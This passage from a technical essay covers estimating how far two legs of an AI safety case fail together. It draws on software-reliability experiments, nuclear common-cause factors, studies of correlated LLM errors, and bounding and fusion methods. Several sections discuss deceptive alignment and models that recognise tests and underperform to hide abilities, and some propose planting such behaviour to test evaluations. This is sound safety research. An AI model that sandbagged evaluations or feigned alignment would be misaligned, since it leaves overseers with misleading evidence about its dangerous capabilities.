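But programs failed together much more often than expected, and in some tests eight of the 27 failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of any eight failing together even once in the million tests would have been below one in ten billion, even if each had failed as often as those success rates allow. Knight and Leveson used a different statistical test. An inventory would have found some overlaps, including the specification, 15 sets of practice data and a supplied function for comparing numbers. It would probably have missed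 another that they mention, the students' surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say that it tested one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The result therefore doesn't show that a second program is worthless. One could calculate correlations for these 27 programs from the counts, but there is no good reason to expect two evaluations of an AI model to be correlated to the same degree.

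Repeating such an experiment for a very strong safety claim may be impossible. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace them. If two legs failed together once in 100,000 cases, an experimenter would need about a million cases to see ten joint failures.

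Correcting faults can also change the dependence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen when one review team corrects both legs of a safety case, because the team removes the faults it recognises and leaves the ones it can't recognise in both legs.

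The subject is topical again because AI has made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. A developer could also generate many versions of an evaluation's code, but if one AI model writes them all, the inventory should include that model.

### Common causes in nuclear plants

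Nuclear engineers have a simple way to allow for joint failures of redundant equipment, such as two pumps that can each cool a reactor. They assume that a fraction β of each pump's failure probability comes from causes that disable both, and that the rest is independent. If each pump fails with probability d:

P(both fail) ≈ βd + ((1 − β)d)²

With d at 1% and β at 0.1, the result is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give. For two equally reliable components that rarely fail, β is almost the same as the correlation between their failures, so an assessor could use β as the correlation. In the inventory above, β would be the fraction of a leg's doubt that is shared, which is half for the suite and a quarter for the trial.

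Analysts estimate β from operating records. They read reports of failed pumps, valves and diesel generators and count the share of failures that were part of a common-cause event. For hardware, β is often between about 0.01 and 0.1. AI safety cases have no comparable records, partly because a faulty argument is rarely as obvious as a failed pump.

Borrowing the hardware values would be risky. Eckhardt and Lee point out that engineers could treat hardware failures as independent because they assumed the parts wore out separately and shared no design faults. Arguments don't wear out, so every fault in one is a design fault. Hardware can have design faults too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A β of 0.1 therefore seems optimistic rather than typical for two legs prepared by the same organisation.

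### Correlated errors in AI models

Researchers have much better data on the errors of AI models, because they can test many models at once on thousands of questions with known answers. These data are most relevant when AI models grade the evidence in both legs. But researchers measure dependence in several ways, not all of which yield a correlation.

Suppose two AI graders judge the same 1,000 cases, each gets 100 wrong, and both are wrong on 50 of the same cases. The correlation between their errors is 0.44. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) would report a joint failure rate of one third, because both are wrong on 50 of the 150 cases where at least one is. An assessor who knows the graders' error rates can convert this joint failure rate into a correlation.

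*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from a measure called error consistency. The two graders are both right or both wrong on 90% of cases, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would be on 82%. Error consistency is the difference between these rates divided by the largest difference possible, (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It equals the correlation whenever the two error rates are equal. The paper's own measure, CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how sure each one is, which makes it better for comparing models but unsuitable for these formulas.

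*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Across 349 models on another set, it was 42%, where random choice would give 13%. These figures don't measure how often both models are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet all 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of questions. A pass-or-fail leg can be wrong about a dangerous model only by passing it, so an assessor needs the rate of joint failure and can ignore agreement on the wrong answer.

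Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with those of human raters. They used a regression to estimate a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies. As with a faulty answer key, mistakes in the human ratings could make that estimate too high.

The largest study of recent models is by Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which covers up to 67 models from 21 providers. For numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. The table sets their correlations beside the others:

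| Source | What the models did | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimated quantities, same model asked repeatedly | 0.91 |
| Chen | Answered questions, best model asked repeatedly | 0.80 |
| Kim and colleagues | Rated résumés, different companies' models | 0.65 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimated quantities, different models | 0.59 |
| Chen | Solved mathematics problems, 67 models | 0.53 |
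| Kohli | Judged whether one sentence follows from another, nine models | 0.39 |
| Chen | Wrote programs for hard problems, 18 models | 0.27 |
| Chen | Answered multiple-choice science questions, 52 models | 0.25 |

Using a different model clearly helps, but choosing one from a different company adds little. On one mixture of questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Better models also tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this after allowing for shared developers and designs, and Goel and colleagues found it among 130 models. The correlation of 0.56 mentioned earlier, which Hossain and colleagues found among three frontier models from different companies, is consistent with this.

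The correlation between two judges in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so an average can hide large differences between pairs. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of the wrong verdicts on those questions, the judge saw a contradiction where there was none. An assessor who found a shared error like this could add it to the inventory as a named fault instead of treating it as an unexplained correlation.

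Question format also affects how often models fail together. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on ten of them. A correlation measured on multiple-choice questions could therefore be a poor guide for a leg that depends on grading long, open-ended work.

Chen's mathematics results also show how easy it is to use a correlation in a formula that needs a different one. The correlation of 0.53 is between scores of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The normal copula needs the correlation between the hidden normal variables behind those scores, which was 0.78. With 0.53, the copula predicts that all 67 models will be wrong on 0.16% of the problems. With 0.78, it predicts 2.1%. The true figure was 5.2%, or 17 problems out of 330. Most of the apparent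 discrepancy came from using the wrong correlation, and the rest from joint failures that no set of pairwise correlations captured. For two models, the copula with the correct correlation made no such error, which is encouraging for an assessor combining two arguments.

The correlations in the table describe errors on single questions, whereas a leg usually averages over many questions. The difference matters in Fortuna and Bertalanič's results, where two answers from the same model to a fixed question had almost uncorrelated errors (between −0.01 and 0.03). The correlation of 0.91 arose because the model was consistently too high on some questions and too low on others. Eckhardt and Lee's result has the same form but concerns failures rather than numerical errors.

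Averaging over hundreds of tasks leaves mainly the bias that affects every task. All 15 models had a positive average error, although for five it wasn't clearly different from zero. Averaging across the models didn't reduce the bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold. The errors of two legs that use AI graders could therefore be more strongly correlated than the graders' verdicts on single tasks suggest.

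### Shared failures in training methods and in tests

Safety cases may also rely on several methods of making a model safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, check seven such methods against seven conditions in which they might fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in ability and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. The result is much like an overlap inventory.

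Three of the methods suit the way companies already train models. One uses human ratings of the model's answers, one uses ratings by another AI model, and one has a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai find that the first can fail in five of the seven conditions, and that the other two can fail in the same five. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly threatens both is that a model might generalise dangerously from its training.

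We can't calculate a correlation from these overlaps, because Dung and Mai don't estimate any probabilities. Five shared conditions that almost never occur would matter less than one that often does. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it depends on fine judgements. Their table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deceptive alignment, but their discussion lists it among the methods at risk. They also leave out safety evaluations, so the table can't show whether the task suite and the human trial would fail together.

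A model that recognises tests and underperforms on them could make the evidence for both arguments misleading, but the assessor cannot calculate a correlation only from how often the model recognises a test. Recognition may not change what the model does, and a model that recognises an automated suite may not recognise a trial with human users. The assessor needs to know how often underperformance would make the evidence for each argument misleading, and how often it would do so for both.

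A developer could estimate this by training several capable models to hide an ability whenever they detect a test, then running both legs on each model. In a hypothetical experiment with 40 models, if the suite missed the ability in 12, the trial missed it in 10 and both missed it in 8, the correlation would be 0.63. The experiment would measure dependence only for planted faults, and natural faults might behave differently, but it would at least test the two legs that the safety case uses.

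### Fifty experts and one model

When no data exist, an assessor has to ask for judgements. Barrett and colleagues tried estimating probabilities for a safety case with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of human experts. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again.

Each copy received one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a technology futurist. Barrett and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to a high 1.5 to encourage variety. The rounds continued until the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of five. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

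Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Metaculus had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and the outcomes were known by the time of the study. The panel was better calibrated than the website's forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The researchers consider the comparison unfair to the panel because the human forecasters sometimes had more than six months of extra information.

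Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the website's, and Barrett and colleagues say this is why the panel scored better. General forecasting questions are also a limited test of whether the panel can judge flaws in a safety case.

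The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight objections to a cyber safety case was sound. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%, although the objections ranged from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators. The panel gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues treat this consistency as a strength, but repeating the procedure with the same model can't reveal an error that all its copies share.

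Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest that the shared error could be large. At their within-model correlation of 0.91, 50 copies would be equivalent to 1.1 independent experts. Three rounds of discussion reduced the disagreement within their teams by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so a panel can reach consensus without getting closer to the truth. Raising the temperature changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. Giving each copy different instructions helped slightly, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of changes tested. Barrett and colleagues used different models and questions, but the designs are similar enough to cast doubt on how much independence 40 roles can create.

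The spread of the answers gives no warning of this. If nine-tenths of the variance were shared, copies whose answers differed by a standard deviation of 10 points would have a common error with a standard deviation of about 30 points. (This applies Fortuna and Bertalanič's proportion to probabilities, which they did not study.)

Barrett and colleagues expect that mixing human experts with AI models would improve the panel. This would help most if the humans answered before seeing the models' estimates. An assessor could also ask the panel for the probability that two legs fail together, which Barrett and colleagues did not try. But if the same panel estimates the doubt in both legs, the panel belongs in the overlap inventory, because a bias towards optimism would make both estimates too low.

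## Bounding the confidence and acting on an overcount

If an assessor can't defend any particular correlation, they can still work out the highest and lowest confidence that two legs could give together. Let c₁ and c₂ be the probabilities that the first and second legs establish the claim. The probability that at least one of them does is:

confidence = c₁ + c₂ − P(both establish the claim)

Only the last term depends on how the legs are related. It can't be larger than the smaller of c₁ and c₂, because both legs can't succeed more often than the weaker one does. It also can't be negative, and if c₁ and c₂ add up to more than 1, it must be at least the excess. Putting these limits into the formula gives the Fréchet bounds for two legs:

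larger of c₁ and c₂ ≤ confidence ≤ smaller of c₁ + c₂ and 1

The two 49% legs that Bloomfield and Rushby consider could therefore give a combined confidence anywhere from 49% to 98%, compared with 74% if they are independent. The upper bound doesn't help for strong legs, since it is 100% for confidences of 95% and 90%. The lower bound for those two legs is 95%, so the joint doubt is at most 5%, the doubt in the better leg.

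With these bounds, an assessor can make some decisions without knowing the correlation. If they would accept a doubt of 5%, the better leg alone is enough. Independent legs leave a doubt of 0.5%, so if the assessor would accept only 0.1%, the case fails unless someone can show that the legs tend to fail at different times. If the dependence is positive, the correlation matters only when the acceptable doubt is between 0.5% and 5%.

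The lower bound presumes that each leg's own confidence already allows for the shared assumption. Suppose the 95% and 90% are correct only if elicitation was full, and there is a 10% chance that it wasn't. If failed elicitation makes both legs worthless, their real confidences are 85.5% and 81%, and the lower bound is 85.5%. This mistake is easy to make because test statistics usually take such assumptions for granted. (Except where a source is named, the inputs to the examples that follow are invented and the calculations are illustrations.)

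The assessor also has to judge each leg using all the evidence. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, the doubt was 2% after a pass in the task suite but 8.5% after a pass in both tests. Applying the bound to the suite's original 98% confidence would wrongly rule out a doubt of 8.5%. The second pass made failed elicitation more likely, so the assessor should have lowered their confidence in the suite before applying the bound.

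Naming a shared assumption narrows the range of the joint doubt. If the doubts of 5% and 10% both include the same 2% chance of failed elicitation, the joint doubt must be at least 2%, so its range is 2% to 5% instead of 0% to 5%.

### Estimates with an unknown correlation

Engineers face a similar problem when several vehicles track the same object and share their estimates. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, explain that keeping track of which sensor supplied which information soon becomes impossible. In their simulation, a car and a truck track a van as it approaches a junction. When the car ignores the correlation between its estimates and the truck's, it counts the same information repeatedly. Its estimate becomes so overconfident that new measurements get little weight, and it overshoots when the van turns. An overcounted safety case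 could similarly lead a developer to dismiss a later warning sign.

Julier and Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection in 1997 for combining estimates whose correlation is unknown. For two estimates of one quantity, x₁ and x₂, with variances v₁ and v₂, the method chooses a number w between 0 and 1 and calculates:

1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂

combined estimate = v × (w x₁/v₁ + (1 − w) x₂/v₂)

Independent estimates have precisions that add. Covariance intersection averages the precisions instead, and the resulting v is never smaller than the true variance.

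For a single quantity, the proof is short. The combined estimate weights x₁ by wv/v₁ and x₂ by (1 − w)v/v₂. Its true variance is largest when the correlation is 1, where it equals v²(w/√v₁ + (1 − w)/√v₂)². The square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares, so this is at most v²(w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂), which equals v.

An average of two precisions can't exceed the higher one, so the best choice of w puts all the weight on the better leg. Forsling and colleagues give an example with variances of 1 and 4, in which the method keeps the first estimate and discards the second. If both variances are 1, as in the running example, every choice of w gives a variance of 1, so the doubt stays at 2.3%, the same as with one leg. For a single quantity, covariance intersection and the Fréchet lower bound therefore both limit the claim to what the better leg supports.

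*State Estimation* (2026) criticises the method as pessimistic because it treats all sources as totally correlated and can't use any independent information they contain. The method is pessimistic, but it guards against every possible correlation rather than assuming a correlation of 1. Suppose an assessor has two estimates with error variances of 1 and 4, assumes a correlation of 1, and then looks for the best weights. The second error would always be twice the first, so 2x₁ − x₂ would seem to have no error. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, warn that optimising for any single assumed covariance underestimates the error. An assessor who wants to assume the worst correlation should fix the weights first.

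The pessimism is also unavoidable if nothing is known about the correlation. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound for two estimates, though a tighter one may exist for three or more.

Covariance intersection can do better than the best single leg when the claim involves several quantities. Suppose a dangerous task requires planning and practical skill, and the claim concerns the sum of the two abilities. The task suite measures planning with a variance of 1 and practical skill with a variance of 9, while the human trial measures planning with a variance of 9 and practical skill with a variance of 1. If the two errors within each leg are uncorrelated, either leg alone estimates the sum with a variance of 10. Setting w to one half gives a variance of 1.8 for the estimate of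 each ability, so the estimate of the sum has a variance of at most 3.6, whatever the correlation between the legs. If the legs were independent, the variance for the sum would be 1.8.

An assessor who knows a little about the dependence can use a less cautious version. Split covariance intersection divides each error into a part that is independent of the other leg and a part whose correlation is unknown. For one quantity, let sᵢ be the variance of the unknown part of leg i and pᵢ the variance of its independent part. In the notation used here, the rule that Cros and colleagues give is:

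1/v = w/(s₁ + w p₁) + (1 − w)/(s₂ + (1 − w) p₂)

In the running example, each of these parts has a variance of 0.5. The best w is one half, which gives a variance of 0.75 and a doubt of 1.05%, the same as in the earlier calculation with a correlation of 0.5. The assessor now only has to defend the claim that at least half of each leg's variance is independent of the other leg, rather than show that elicitation affects both legs equally.

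Another option, described by Forsling and colleagues, is to set a limit on the correlation. For the two equal legs in the running example, the guaranteed variance is (1 + limit)/2. If the assessor is sure the correlation is no higher than 0.8, the guaranteed variance is 0.9 and the doubt is 1.75%.

All these methods require the variance of each estimate to be large enough at the start, just as the Fréchet lower bound requires a confidence in each leg that isn't overstated. They also guarantee only a variance, and if elicitation either works or fails completely, using a normal curve to convert that variance into a doubt can still give a figure that is much too low. The Fréchet bounds are safer in that case because they use probabilities directly.

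### Modelling the dependence

If the bounds are too wide to support a decision, the assessor needs a model of how the legs depend on each other. Two recent proposals require quite different inputs.

Herd and colleagues use subjective logic, which separates a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. An opinion divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It also has a base rate, the probability that the claim would have without evidence. For r favourable and s unfavourable observations, and the usual allowance of 2 for prior uncertainty:

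belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

With 18 favourable observations, none unfavourable and a base rate of 50%, belief is 0.9, uncertainty is 0.1 and the probability is 95%.

For independent evidence, cumulative fusion adds the observations from the two sources. For dependent evidence, averaging fusion takes the mean number of observations. The table applies both rules to two pairs of legs with only favourable observations:

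| Observations in each leg | Confidence in each leg | Cumulative fusion | Averaging fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 18 | 95% and 95% | 97.4% | 95% |
| 38 and 8 | 97.5% and 90% | 97.9% | 96% |

In the second row, where the legs are unequal, averaging fusion gives less confidence than the better leg alone, so an assessor would do better to ignore the weaker leg. Cumulative fusion is also cautious, because it treats the second leg as more observations of the same kind. It leaves more than 2% doubt, whereas multiplying the doubts would leave only 0.25% in either row. Switching from cumulative to averaging fusion roughly doubles the doubt in these examples, so an assessor who compares the two rules could miss a much larger overcount.

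Neither rule can be adjusted for partial dependence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is often not independent, for instance when several metrics use the same dataset or AI model, and they suggest representing shared sources explicitly in future work. Their treatment of assumptions already does part of this. For an assumption such as full elicitation, the assessor gives one opinion about the claim if the assumption holds, another if it doesn't, and a third about whether it holds. After combining the three, the assessor marks the assumption as used so that nobody discounts the claim for it again further up the argument.

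Every link in the argument needs a similar pair of opinions, one for when its premise is true and one for when it is false. In Herd and colleagues' worked example, each link has a belief of 0.95 if its premise is true and complete disbelief if it is false. Even with complete belief in all the evidence supplied, belief in the top-level claim is only 0.86. An assessor therefore needs to examine the links as carefully as the test results.

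The Bayesian network that Bloomfield and Rushby use for software testing represents a shared source directly, since the system and the test oracle both depend on the specification. Testability means how likely tests based on the specification are to reveal whether it is correct. These are the probabilities they assume:

| Event | If the specification is correct | If the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
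| Testability is high | 95% | 20% |
| The system is correct | 99% | 50% |
| The oracle is correct, given high testability | 99% | 2% |
| The oracle is correct, given low testability | 70% | 1% |

The specification has a 99% chance of being correct. The test result depends on the system and the oracle:

| Event | If the oracle is correct | If the oracle is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct system passes | 100% | 50% |
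| An incorrect system passes | 5% | 30% |

Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect system passes 33% of the time without the testability check and 13% of the time with it. These rates don't follow from the printed probabilities, under which an incorrect system never passes more than 30% of the time. Recalculating from the tables gives 13.7% and 7.6%. The published rates would follow if a wrong oracle passed an incorrect system about 86% of the time. The check cuts the risk by nearly half using the printed probabilities, and by more than half using the published rates.

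The same tables show the effect of the shared specification. If the oracle were wrong as often overall, but its errors were independent of the system's, an incorrect system would pass only 5.9% of the time. An assessor who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of accepting a faulty system by a factor of more than two.

This small network needs 13 probabilities, and Littlewood and Wright's main example needs 12. Some are hard to estimate. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, argue that people usually can't reliably estimate how likely a conclusion is when one of its premises is false. They instead calculate a lower limit on belief by giving the conclusion zero probability in those cases. This is sensible for premises that must all hold, but it would be too strict across two legs, because one leg can fail while the other still supports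 the claim. An assessor should therefore apply it within each leg.

If the legs share one or two named assumptions, a Bayesian network seems the better choice, since it models directly what happens when each assumption fails. Subjective logic is more useful when the main difficulty is that some parts of the argument have very little evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using simple rules for most of an argument and saving networks for the steps with complicated dependencies. Software can't derive the network from the argument, because the argument doesn't contain the dependencies.

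### Choosing what to improve

Once the assessor has found an overcount, the developer must decide how to respond. By the earlier bound for two legs, the total doubt is at most a + (1 − a)r, where a is the residual doubt if at least one leg's assumption holds and r is the probability that both fail. If a is 1% and r is 5%, the bound is 5.95%.

| | Residual doubt of 1% | Residual doubt of 10% |
|---|---|---|
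| No change | 5.95% | 14.5% |
| Halve the residual doubt | 5.5% | 9.75% |
| Halve the joint failure probability | 3.5% | 12.25% |

In the first column, halving the joint failure probability reduces the total doubt about five times as much as halving the residual doubt. In the second column, halving the residual doubt has the larger effect. The formula is symmetric in a and r, so halving the larger of the two always reduces the total doubt more.

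The costs may differ. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example of protection software, about 4,600 tests without a failure leave a residual doubt of 1%. Halving that doubt takes only about 700 more tests. But if the joint failure probability is 5%, those tests lower the total by less than half a percentage point, and investigating the shared assumption would be worth up to five times their cost.

To investigate whether elicitation was full, the developer could train a model to hide a known ability and see whether the team can draw it out. Suppose this check would catch four out of five elicitation failures and never raise a false alarm. A pass would lower the probability of failed elicitation from 5% to about 1%, and the total doubt from 5.95% to 2.0%. If the check caught only half the failures, a pass would lower the total doubt to 3.5%. If it used the same flawed prompts as the original tests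 and missed the same failures, a pass would not lower the doubt at all. When a check finds a problem, the developer can fix the elicitation but then has to repeat both legs.

The developer could also add a leg that doesn't depend on elicitation, such as an argument that the training data lacked the information needed for the dangerous task. Even a weak leg can help a lot. If the new leg has a 20% chance of failing, independently of everything else, the total doubt falls from 5.95% to 1.2%. If it fails in half of the cases where the first two both fail, the total is 3.0%. A third test that relied on the same elicitation could not bring the total below 5%, however many tasks it contained. The developer should also check whether the new leg shares assumptions with the others, and remember that a favourable result can lower confidence if it raises the probability that the test is faulty.

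The developer could instead weaken the claim by raising the danger threshold. In the earlier example, where elicitation had a 5% chance of missing 3 units of ability, the doubt was 4.9%. Raising the threshold by 1 unit reduces the doubt to 2.5%. Raising it by 2 units reduces the doubt to 0.11%, because the margin is then large enough to keep the model below the threshold even if elicitation failed. The weaker claim still has to support the intended use. If a model just above the original threshold would be dangerous, the developer needs extra safeguards or a narrower group of users before relying on the higher threshold.

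Whoever approves the model based on the weaker, conditional claim "If elicitation was full, the model is below the threshold" must add back the 5% doubt about elicitation. The conditional claim would have a doubt of only 1% in the first column of the table because it assumes that elicitation was full.

Testing the shared assumption is usually the best first step, because a successful check strengthens every leg that relies on it. If nobody can design a convincing check, adding a different kind of leg is the next best option. Weakening the claim makes more sense when it is stronger than the intended use requires.

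### What the assessor should report

A report on the combined legs should name the assumptions they share and explain how each leg would change if one of those assumptions failed. It should also give the range of dependence the assessor tried, since a single correlation makes a rough judgement look more precise than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running "what if" calculations when the correlation is unknown and investigating further if the answer makes a significant difference.

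The most useful number is often the value at which the decision would change. Take the legs from the overlap inventory, with doubts of 5% and 10%, and suppose the assessor will accept a joint doubt of up to 2%:

| Correlation between failures | Joint doubt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | Accept |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | Accept |
| 0.23 | 2.0% | Changes here |
| 0.33, from the inventory | 2.7% | Reject |
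| 0.69, the highest possible | 5.0% | Reject |

Few people have an intuition for a correlation of 0.23, so the report should express it as a conditional probability. In this case, if the task suite missed a dangerous ability, there is a 40% chance that the human trial missed it too. An expert can dispute that figure without knowing the formulas.

The assessor can also express the same turning point as the chance that the shared assumption fails. In the inventory, the chance of failed elicitation was 2%. If it were 1.3%, with the other causes of failure unchanged, the joint doubt would fall to 2%. An elicitation check that catches about 35% of elicitation failures, with no false alarms, would be enough to change the decision if the model passed it.
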